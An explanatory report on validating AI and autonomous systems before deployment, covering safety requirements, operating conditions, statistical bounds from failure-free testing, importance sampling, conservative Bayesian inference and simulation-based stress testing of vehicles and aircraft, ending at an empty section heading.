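# Validating AI systems before deployment in safety-relevant domains, and the role of academic research centres

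## What does it mean to validate an AI system before deployment?

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it does what its users and the public need, safely, in the conditions where people will use it. This matters most in safety-relevant domains, where a failure can kill, injure or cause comparable harm. These domains include aviation, medicine, road transport and, more recently, general-purpose AI models that companies release to millions of people. Engineers knew how to judge safety in fields like aviation long before machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, puts the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. The methods behind that record depend on specifying what each part of the system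 should do, which nobody can do completely for a component that learns from examples.

### From a hazard to a requirement

A driverless car may use a neural network to recognise stop signs in camera images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters adjusted during training. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as the car entering a junction without stopping. If the network misses a sign, the car may still stop, because a stored map may also mark the junction. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and the National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on that level, since it cannot be calculated, and they may choose different levels for the same aircraft in commercial and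 military service.

A safety requirement states what the system must do to keep a hazard's risk tolerable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that detects pedestrians. At the level of the whole car, the detector must identify people on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement could apply to any technology, so the engineers restate it for a network that draws boxes on images. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Other measurable targets include detecting a person's presence with an accuracy of at least 0.93 across a defined range of lighting.

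The stop-sign detector needs to go through the same steps, and part of what people intend can be lost at each one. For example, must the car stop for a sign held by a crossing guard, or for one painted on an advertisement? A human driver decides such cases without instructions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend and the explicit requirements that developers build and test against.

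Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, while validation also checks whether those requirements are adequate. For example, if a detector must find 99% of stop signs at 50 metres and it finds 99.5%, it passes verification. But a car travelling fast on a wet road may need more than 50 metres to stop, so it could still run the junction. Validation has to catch that problem. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a systems-engineering handbook, says these meanings do not change when a system contains AI. However, machine-learning researchers often use "validation" much more narrowly, to mean testing how well a model performs on data held back from training, as *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) points out.

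Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets the rules of its field. It is based on evidence from verification and validation, so it can be no more reliable than that evidence.

### Where the claim is supposed to hold

Any safety claim applies to stated operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. These are the places, weather, speeds and uses for which the developer vouches for the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. The safety claim doesn't cover a Chinese sign, which is outside the detector's operating conditions. It does cover a rare European sign, but the network may never have learned to recognise it if it appears in only a handful of training images. The network can also miss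 a particular European sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The last two failures are the worrying ones because they occur in conditions where the developer has said the system is safe.

A system's operating conditions are hard to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the parameters and their ranges from the relations among the parameters. The ranges are often easy to state, but the relations, such as how a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility, can be almost impossible to set out in advance.

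An alternative developed at the German Aerospace Center derives the conditions from recorded operation. Each recorded condition *xᵢ* has a function *αᵢ(x)* that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The functions combine as *α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))*, and a new condition *x* counts as inside the set when *α(x)* reaches a chosen threshold. The method gives the same answer every time and does not need an expert to foresee every interaction, but its results depend on which conditions happened to be recorded.

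The car must also detect when it has left its operating conditions. The National Academies committee points out that this can be circular, because a check for fog may itself rely on a learned vision component that makes errors.

### Why learned components are hard to assure

Safety engineers traditionally work down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests that match each requirement. For a learned component, training examples replace the detailed specification. The National Academies committee considers that specification permanently incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that the network will respond sensibly to inputs that fall between its training examples.

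A system can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The way examples are labelled also matters. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model had 30% fewer errors when three specialists discussed each label instead of taking a majority vote.

Testers cannot try every input. A colour picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 72,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but no one has a formula that picks out those that show a stop sign. Even "coverage" is hard to define, because every photograph is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel. A change too faint for a person to see can also matter, and one such change made a well-known image classifier label a school bus an ostrich.

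Testers therefore sample inputs and report an average score, which can mislead. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures show stop signs in clear weather and 200 show them in snow. A detector that finds 99.5% of the clear signs and half of the snowy ones scores 98.5% overall. If snow covers 30% of the signs the car encounters in winter, the score drops to about 85%, though the detector hasn't changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the right answer for each input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Ordinary training makes the problem worse because it minimises average error, and so tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

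Averages also weight all mistakes equally. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph.

Even a good average error rate falls far short of what safety engineers expect. The National Academies committee describes a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, as excellent, whereas critical subsystems in established practice can have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because a misread image does not necessarily make a subsystem fail, and a car sees the same sign in many successive frames. But the same snow or low sun can affect all of those frames, so their errors do not cancel out as independent errors would. The committee doubts that statistical learning alone can close the gap and wants systems designed on the assumption that the detector will sometimes be wrong.

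Retraining also complicates validation. A developer who learns about the snow problem will add snowy pictures and train again, which changes parameters throughout the network. Pullum lists this among the known difficulties of the field under the label "change anything, change everything". The new detector may be better in snow and slightly worse at dusk. Because the old test results came from a different network, the retrained detector counts as a new product for the purposes of evidence. A detector that is never retrained gradually goes out of date as roads, signs and vehicles change.

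### A first map of the methods

Myllyaho and colleagues searched four databases up to March 2020 for reports of validated, practical AI systems, and narrowed 1,164 papers to 90. They sorted the validation methods into four groups. Some papers used several methods, so the group counts add up to more than 90.

| Method | What the testers do | With the stop-sign detector | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
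| Trial | Run the whole system in its real setting or a close copy | Drive the car through junctions on a road or test track | 55 |
| Simulation | Put the system, or a model of it, in artificial surroundings | Feed it computer-generated streets | 31 |
| Model-centred validation | Test the trained model by itself | Score it on photographs held back from training | 15 or 16 (the review gives both) |
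| Expert opinion | Ask outside specialists in the field of use | Ask driving examiners which misses matter | 3 |

Trials test everything together, including the sensors and the people, but they are laborious and can be dangerous. Simulation is faster and removes the danger, but the simulator may not resemble the world closely enough. One service robot for a care home passed its laboratory tests, but when it invited people to "touch me" in later validation, they touched it all over instead of on its screen. Model-centred tests are the easiest to repeat, but they leave out the rest of the system. Experts can set priorities that test scores don't capture. For example, fire officers who reviewed a system for managing emergency resources were willing to accept lower accuracy than its designers might have assumed.

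All 13 papers that combined methods included a trial, often after simulation or model tests had removed the early faults. Only three of the 90 studies reached the level of realism that the review counts as industrial, and 76 did not discuss the validity of their own results.

The four groups sort methods mainly by where the testing happens, while other researchers sort them by the question a test should answer. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) survey methods that test a system in simulation without looking inside it. They distinguish between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For the car, that means asking whether any combination of sun, snow and speed makes it run a junction, which such combination is most likely, and how often it will run one. *Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz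 and colleagues, covers these methods alongside mathematical methods for working out which states a system can reach, and tools for explaining its behaviour and monitoring it in use.

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with software tools, have further widened what validation must cover. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating them, 209 of which date from 2025 or 2026, and identifies five places where older testing assumptions fail. The same test can give different results on two runs. Failures often arise between components that work well separately. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to state exactly, the environment keeps changing, and an agent's behaviour can drift after release.

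Of the 262 papers, 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure volume, not quality. Still, Myllyaho and colleagues had found a similar gap five years earlier, when just 14 of the 90 papers they reviewed described any method for checking a system after deployment. The US Food and Drug Administration has already issued final guidance on plans in which the maker of a medical device sets out in advance how it will change the device's AI and test those changes.

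The field still has no agreed ranking of all this evidence. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) proposes one as a first attempt, with separate scales for how well a test was conducted and how far its result applies to other settings. The US standards agency NIST put specific methods in an appendix to its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* because they vary so much and some are immature. Its later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage process for building their own assessments, which leaves the choice of tests largely to them.

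### Who takes part in the decision

The developer produces most of the evidence. For the stop-sign detector, it derives the requirements, gathers the pictures and trains the network. Under Hawkins and colleagues' approach, the developer keeps three separate sets of data, one for training, one for its own tests and one for verification afterwards.

An independent tester should hold that last set. Hodge and colleagues make independent testing a condition of deployment, and a detector that fails goes back for more data or revised requirements. The National Academies committee would also have the testers write their own data requirements. Otherwise, a tester who borrows the developer's list of weather conditions will overlook snow if the developer did.

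Standards committees agree on what developers should document and what testers should measure, but they do not examine individual systems. The international committee SC 42 covers AI in general, and the engineering society SAE has a committee for AI in aviation. Research findings often enter practice through these committees. NIST writes drafts on AI testing with public comment and submits them to standards bodies, which may change them. However, many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

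A regulator compares the developer's documentation with the law. The documentation may include a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Laws rarely specify tests, so someone has to translate the legal requirements into specific checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) does this for European law, sorting checks by type and by the part of the system they examine.

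In some fields, no authority has the power to demand a file before deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government but cannot legally compel companies to share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The American framework for testing such models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

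The deploying organisation, such as a taxi operator or a hospital, makes the last decision before use and knows things that the others do not. A taxi operator knows how much snow its city gets. A hospital that runs cancer screening knows how closely a clinician will check the output, which changes how accurate the software needs to be. The deploying organisation also sees failures first, and unless it reports them to the developer and the regulator, they get no new evidence from the system's use after release. The developer holds every test log, but the deploying organisation may receive little more than a certificate and a manual.

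Academic research centres are better seen as participants among the other five parties than as a sixth. The term here covers university-based groups that develop, apply or teach validation methods, including laboratories that universities run for governments. Examples include the York programme behind the AMLAS guidance and the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. According to Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, the Stanford laboratory's director came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which is an example of the government-sponsored kind. The term excludes national research agencies such as the German Aerospace Center, government testers and companies' own research teams, although their staff often write papers with university colleagues. A centre may invent a test method, run it on a developer's system, help a committee to standardise it and train the regulator's future staff, so its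 role in each decision needs to be stated.

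## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

Suppose an independent tester shows the stop-sign detector *n* signs and it finds every one. Its failure probability *P*, the chance of a miss in one test, could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have turned up yet. But the tester can work out how large *P* could be before *n* tests without a miss would be surprising.

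### What a clean record supports

If the tests are independent, the detector passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *P*)ⁿ. The tester sets this equal to 5% and solves for *P*:

*P* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A detector with a failure probability above 3 divided by the number of tests would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so statisticians call this value a 95% upper confidence limit. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A claim of at most one in a billion, the level that engineers expect of some critical subsystems, requires about 3 billion, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

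Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% is based only on how often a worse system would have passed the test. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough, because the calculation leaves out how likely the detector was to be good enough before it was tested.

Good detectors can fail this test too. A detector that misses one sign in 10,000 on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 signs without a miss. One that misses one in 100,000 still has a 26% chance of at least one miss. After a single miss, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim.

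The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, they come from real use, and the system stays the same. The first condition is easy to violate. Suppose the 30,000 tests are video frames from 100 drives, and low sun or a dirty lens makes the detector fail on every frame of a drive or on none. The tester then has only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from one in 10,000 to about three in 100. Passing every test in clear weather also doesn't show that the detector works in snow, and if the developer retrains the detector, the count starts again from zero.

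### Direct sampling and its error

A limit is enough for a yes-or-no claim, but developers often want to know the failure probability itself, and they usually estimate it in a simulator. In direct Monte Carlo estimation, they draw *N* sets of conditions *x* from *p(x)*, the distribution of conditions in real use. They run the system on each one and divide the number of failures by *N*. The estimate is right on average, but individual estimates scatter around the truth. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the size of that scatter relative to *P*:

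relative error = √((1 − *P*) / (*N* · *P*))

For rare failures, the relative error in the estimated failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A developer who wants an error of 10% needs about 100 failures. That takes a million runs when the probability of failure, *P*, is one in 10,000, and 100 billion when it is one in a billion. In a set of Stanford lecture slides, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) reports running simulations for about a month just to compare vision models that were 99.99% accurate.

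Too few runs can give a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate. For example, a system might face one disturbance, such as a gust of wind, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system fails when the disturbance exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 0.0000317. In 10,000 runs, the developer expects 0.3 failures, and the relative error of the estimated rate is near 180%. About 73% of developers who tried this would see no failures and estimate the rate as zero. Most of the others would see one failure and estimate the rate as one in 10,000, about three times the true rate.

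### Making failures common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the developer draws conditions from a different distribution *q(x)*, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for how much more often it occurs under the proposal than in real use:

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ **1**{*xᵢ* fails} · *p(xᵢ)* / *q(xᵢ)*

Here **1**{*xᵢ* fails} equals 1 if the system fails under conditions *xᵢ* and 0 otherwise. In the example, the developer can use a normal distribution centred at 4 instead of 0, so about half of the 10,000 runs fail. A failure at *x* gets the weight *e*^(8 − 4*x*), which is about 0.00034 at *x* = 4 and 0.000006 at *x* = 5. The relative error falls to about 2%. Direct sampling would need about 70 million runs to do as well.

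The proposal has to cover every way in which the system can fail. Suppose the same system also fails when the disturbance drops below −4, which doubles the true failure probability. A proposal centred at 4 will almost never produce such a value, so the developer will get the same estimate as before, with the same apparent 2% error, even though it is now half the true rate. If one such value did appear, its weight would be about 26 billion and it would dominate the estimate. Arief therefore recommends centring the proposal on the boundaries of all the failure regions. The problem also affects estimates of how often a language model produces a rare kind of output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the proposal has made failures more frequent.

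### Finding a good proposal

A developer can see where to put the proposal when there is only one disturbance, but a simulated flight may have hundreds. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, each as often relative to the others as in real use. Every failure would then carry the same weight, equal to *P*, and the estimate would have no error. Building this proposal requires already knowing *P*, so the cross-entropy method looks for the closest match within a simple family, such as the normal distributions.

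The method, described in a survey by Corso and colleagues, works in rounds. In each round, the developer draws samples from the current proposal and scores how close each one came to failure. Early rounds may contain no failures, so the developer relaxes the definition of failure until the worst 1% to 20% of the samples count. The developer then refits the proposal to those samples, using importance weights, and repeats until the relaxed definition matches the real one.

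In the example with failures above 4, suppose the developer starts from the standard normal distribution, keeps the worst 10% of a large sample and moves only the centre. The worst 10% lie above about 1.3, and their average, 1.8, becomes the new centre. The next two rounds move the centre to 3.3 and then to 4.2, close to the value chosen by hand.

Researchers have used the cross-entropy method on driverless cars and aircraft collision avoidance systems. A related method, multilevel splitting, also relaxes the definition of failure in stages. The developer estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next and multiplies the results, without fitting a distribution. Five stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a failure probability of one in 100,000, and a one-in-ten chance is easy to estimate. Corso and colleagues note that this approach works better when there are many disturbances.

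### A runway detector in 999 runs

Both methods need a score for near misses, which some systems do not provide. A runway detector, for example, either finds the runway or misses it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases, developed at Stanford and Xwing, a company that was working on an autonomous cargo aircraft.

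Their method relies on a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of tests nobody has run. They used a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure *f(x)* for any condition *x* and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the algorithm picks three new tests, runs them in the simulator and refits the surrogate. The first test is where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference in early rounds for conditions that are likely in real use. The second is on the predicted border between success and failure, where *f(x)*(1 − *f(x)*) is largest. The third is drawn at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, with likely conditions drawn more often, to imitate the ideal proposal.

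Combining the three rules matters because a method can find many failures and still misjudge how often they happen. Moss and colleagues tested the rules separately and together on an artificial problem with two failure regions and a limit of 90 runs. Drawing only from the predicted failure region produced the most failures, in 71% of runs, but the estimated failure probability was off by 22%. Testing only along the border gave an error of 94%. Using all three rules gave an error of under 4%.

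After the last round, the researchers apply the surrogate to a grid of 500 by 500 conditions. They weight each grid point by its likelihood in real use, then estimate *P* as the share of the total weight at points where the surrogate predicts failure.

Xwing's detector was a neural network for finding runway corners in pictures from a forward-facing camera. The researchers generated the pictures in a flight simulator, varying the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). They assumed that in real use the angles would cluster around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gave more weight to short distances. In 999 simulator runs they found 571 failures and estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, or about one missed runway in 170. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Direct sampling would have produced only about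 six failures in 999 runs, with a relative error of about 40%.

Nobody knows this detector's true failure probability, so the experiment can't show how accurate 0.0058 is. The best evidence of accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers, where the error was below 1% after 999 runs. Moss and colleagues emphasise that the 0.0058 estimate depends heavily on the angles and distances they assumed, and that flight records would give a more realistic model. They also suggest flying some of the simulated approaches to check the simulator. They did not vary the weather, time of day or runway. Xwing funded the work and employed two of the four authors. The method was already supplementing the aircraft's certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

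### Proposals that a network learns

A grid with 500 values per condition quickly becomes impossible as conditions are added, since ten conditions would need 500¹⁰ points. Several recent methods instead train a neural network as the proposal. Many use a normalizing flow, a network that turns a simple normal distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the developer can calculate the exact probability of each sample, which is needed to compute the importance weights.

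Kruse and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method in the flow's simple space and mapped the results back. For a simulated racing car with a failure probability of 0.0062, their estimate was 4% too low. The method did much worse on a simulated F-16 fighter whose control system pulls it out of dives. Ten million direct simulations put the failure probability at 0.0043. The ordinary cross-entropy method gave an estimate of practically zero, and the flow version was still about 61% too low. The flow version's 20 repeat runs agreed almost perfectly, so repetition would not have exposed the error. The flow version used 300,000 samples on average, and the same number of direct simulations would have given an estimate with a relative error of about 3%, so a learned proposal is worth the risk of a hidden error only when failures are much rarer.

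Helal and Evira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, try to prevent such misses with a mixture of several components that share one flow. A penalty during training pushes the components apart so that they don't all settle on the same failure region. Some training samples come from a broad distribution so that the search continues elsewhere. On a two-variable problem with a failure probability of 0.000000251, their estimates averaged the right value and varied by 1.2% between runs. Each run took about 350,000 evaluations, whereas direct sampling would need about 27 billion for the same precision.

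The same experiments show that the method can fail when the mixture has too few components. On a problem with four separate failure regions, typical errors were 38% to 51% with two components, compared with 1% to 3% with four. Helal and Elvira say the number of components is straightforward to choose when the developer knows how many failure regions there are, but for a new aircraft or car, developers often need the testing to find that out. The test problems were also mathematical formulas, not simulations of working systems.

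*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses systems with very many disturbances, which usually have far fewer distinct ways of failing. Its proposals therefore vary along a small number of learned directions, and its tests include an aircraft ground collision avoidance system. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) addresses a more basic difficulty. Importance sampling needs an explicit *p(x)*, which developers of autonomous systems rarely have. DiffTilt uses a learned generative model instead, so the resulting failure rate can be no more realistic than that model.

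A developer who cannot be sure of having found every failure region can also estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. Arief describes a method that does this by deliberately drawing the failure region too large. The bound is enough to support a claim that failures are rarer than some limit. With many disturbances, however, the bound becomes loose, and it is hard to guarantee that the enlarged region contains every failure.

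### Counting evidence from before the tests

The bound for clean tests does not depend on how carefully the detector was engineered. Bayesian inference lets an assessor take the engineering into account. The assessor first states a prior, which gives the probability of each value of *P* before testing, and then updates it with the test results. But when the tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify in detail.

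Researchers at City, University of London (now City St George's) developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. Zhao and colleagues, from City and Heriot-Watt University, applied it to driverless cars. The assessor makes only limited statements, such as being 90% confident that the system meets a design goal *ε*. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that *P* is at most *b*. If the tests are clean, this worst prior allows only two values. It gives *ε* the assessor's confidence *θ*, and it gives a value at the edge of *b* the remaining 1 − *θ*. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

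*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is one failure in 10,000, the design goal is one in a million and the assessor wants to end up 95% confident. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 10% | about 51,900 |

The calculation without a prior required 30,000 tests, so in this case earlier evidence reduces the number needed only if it makes the assessor more than about 50% confident. No number of failure-free tests can support a claim stricter than the design goal. Zhao and colleagues found that prior confidence had the same effect on the testing needed to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The requirement was 69 million miles without a death at 90% prior confidence and 476 million at 10%,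 compared with 275 million in a RAND Corporation study that used no prior.

The main dispute is over where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simulation, the track record of similar systems, and verification of simple backup systems that do not use machine learning. Failure-free tests can't easily provide it, because even 90% classical confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes 2.3 million of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

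In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept that the evidence may not determine a single correct prior. They argue that formal procedures for questioning experts make the judgement transparent and repeatable, and that if several priors are defensible, assessors should show how the result changes between them. This is reasonable, but a regulator could still have to choose between 7,500 tests and 51,900. A high prior is easiest to defend when the system has a simple, verified backup, and hardest when a learned component works alone and has no close predecessors.

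In a 2026 article, Popov challenged the claim that the method is conservative. Popov found that its results were sometimes more optimistic than those of a model that distinguishes between a car's operating modes. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor uses, and that Popov's version left out the modes.

Their own calculations show that such omissions can make a safety monitor in a car look safer. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after about 900 billion failure-free decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more failure-free decisions to become 95% confident again. If the records don't give the type, the calculated number is about a thousandth of that.

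Tests without failures can even reduce confidence if their results may not be independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some chance that successive results are linked, confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero as failure-free tests accumulated, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, had already found that if assessors start testing below a minimum level of confidence, even favourable results will eventually make them less confident.

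An update to the system raises a similar question about how much the old version's record counts as evidence. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death when its maker releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the original version needed. The requirement is so high because the assessor in this example has no separate evidence that the new version meets the design goal, only a belief that it is probably no less safe than the old one.

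## How do researchers find dangerous failures that ordinary tests miss?

Random tests seldom reveal a rare failure, but engineers might be able to fix it before release if they saw it happen. Researchers therefore search for failures, usually in a simulator, with a program that picks the wind, traffic or sensor errors most likely to cause them.

### Any failure or the most likely one

In the usual arrangement, as the Stanford AI Lab describes it, a simulator contains the system under test, such as a car's driving software, and an environment, such as a street with a pedestrian. At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, which can be anything in the environment that varies, from a sensor error to the pedestrian's next movement. The system responds, the simulator moves to the next time step, and the run fails if the system breaks a safety requirement. Testers treat the system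 as a black box, without looking inside it. According to Corso and colleagues, this is often the only feasible approach for large, complex systems.

Falsification can be too easy because it accepts any failure. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driving software to avoid a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely failure, which is the failing sequence with the highest probability under a model of how disturbances occur in real use.

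Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies to each failing sequence separately and doesn't limit the total probability of failure, since many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk.

### Turning a requirement into a number

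A search needs to know whether it is getting closer to a failure, and a plain pass or fail doesn't show that. Testers therefore turn the requirement into a margin. Suppose a car's centre must always stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian. The margin of a run is its smallest distance minus 2.5:

*ρ* = minₜ *dist(t)* − 2.5

If the distances during a run are 9, 6, 3.4, 4.1 and 7 metres, the margin is 0.9. The search might then make the pedestrian set off half a second later, and the smallest distance might drop to 2.9 metres, a margin of 0.4. The run still passes, but the smaller margin is a reason to try a longer delay. If the smallest distance in the next run is 2.2 metres, the margin is −0.3 and the search has found a failure.

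Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, which has standard rules for calculating the margin. "Always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" becomes a maximum. These rules can produce margins that are hard to search. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The margin is then the minimum over time of the larger of two values, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the larger value is 2,500 whether they are 50 or 200 feet apart vertically, so the search gets no signal that matching their altitudes brings a collision closer. Corso and colleagues suggest rescaling the variables, but that requires knowing their ranges in advance.

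### Three families of search

Optimisation methods repeatedly adjust the whole sequence of disturbances to reduce the margin. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it escape sequences that small changes can't improve. These methods suit simulators that output only the margin at the end of a run. They work poorly on long runs, because ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps make 10⁵⁰ sequences.

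Path-planning methods from robotics build a sequence of disturbances step by step, extending partial sequences they have already tried. A rapidly exploring random tree picks a random target situation, finds the closest situation it has already reached and looks for a disturbance that leads from there towards the target. Researchers have used it to find adaptive cruise control failures in which the car ahead moved in complicated ways that random sampling would rarely produce. The method works well when testers can read the simulator's full state and restart it from any point. It also needs a measure of how close two situations are, which is hard to define when they combine positions, speeds and angles.

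Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses the next disturbance based on the current situation, by rewarding choices that lead towards failure. It works better with long runs and with randomness that testers don't control, and many of its algorithms need only a simulator that can restart from the beginning. However, training can take a very large number of runs and is sometimes unreliable.

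### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning or tree search to look for the most likely failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced it for aircraft. Koren and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, 35 metres away, as a pedestrian starts to cross. The state *s* is the situation in the simulator, including where the car and pedestrian are. The action *x* is the disturbance, here the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors. In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward for a run has two parts:

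- At every step before the end, the search receives log *p(x | s)*, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in that situation.
- At the end, it receives a bonus *R* if the run has failed, or loses the miss distance *d* if it has not.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total. A simplified example shows why the bonus has to be large enough. Suppose the pedestrian walks on with probability 0.9 or stops with probability 0.1 at each of three steps.

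| Pedestrian's steps | Outcome | Sum of logs | Total with *R* = 0 | Total with *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, stop, walk | Collision | −2.5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Stop, stop, walk | Collision | −4.7 | −4.7 | 5.3 |
| Walk, walk, walk | Misses by 3 metres | −0.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

Without a bonus, the harmless third run scores higher than the second, which ends in a collision. With a bonus of 10, both collisions score higher than the harmless run, and the more likely collision scores highest.

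Many simulators don't let testers read the state or set the disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues received their aircraft system as a compiled program whose state they couldn't read, so they had the search choose random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

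The search itself is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree is a seed. Each iteration starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *Q* is the average reward that followed this seed, *N* is the number of visits to the current point, *n* is the number of times this seed has been tried there, and *c* sets how much to explore. The second term is large for rarely tried seeds. The algorithm adds new seeds slowly so that it can revisit old ones. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a point with 100 visits has about 25 branches. When the algorithm reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also records the best run so far.

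Neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can identify which early sequences of seeds tend to end badly, but not that stronger gusts are worse than weak ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a later system for small drones using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. They found that it performed significantly better than tree search.

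### What the searches found in aircraft systems

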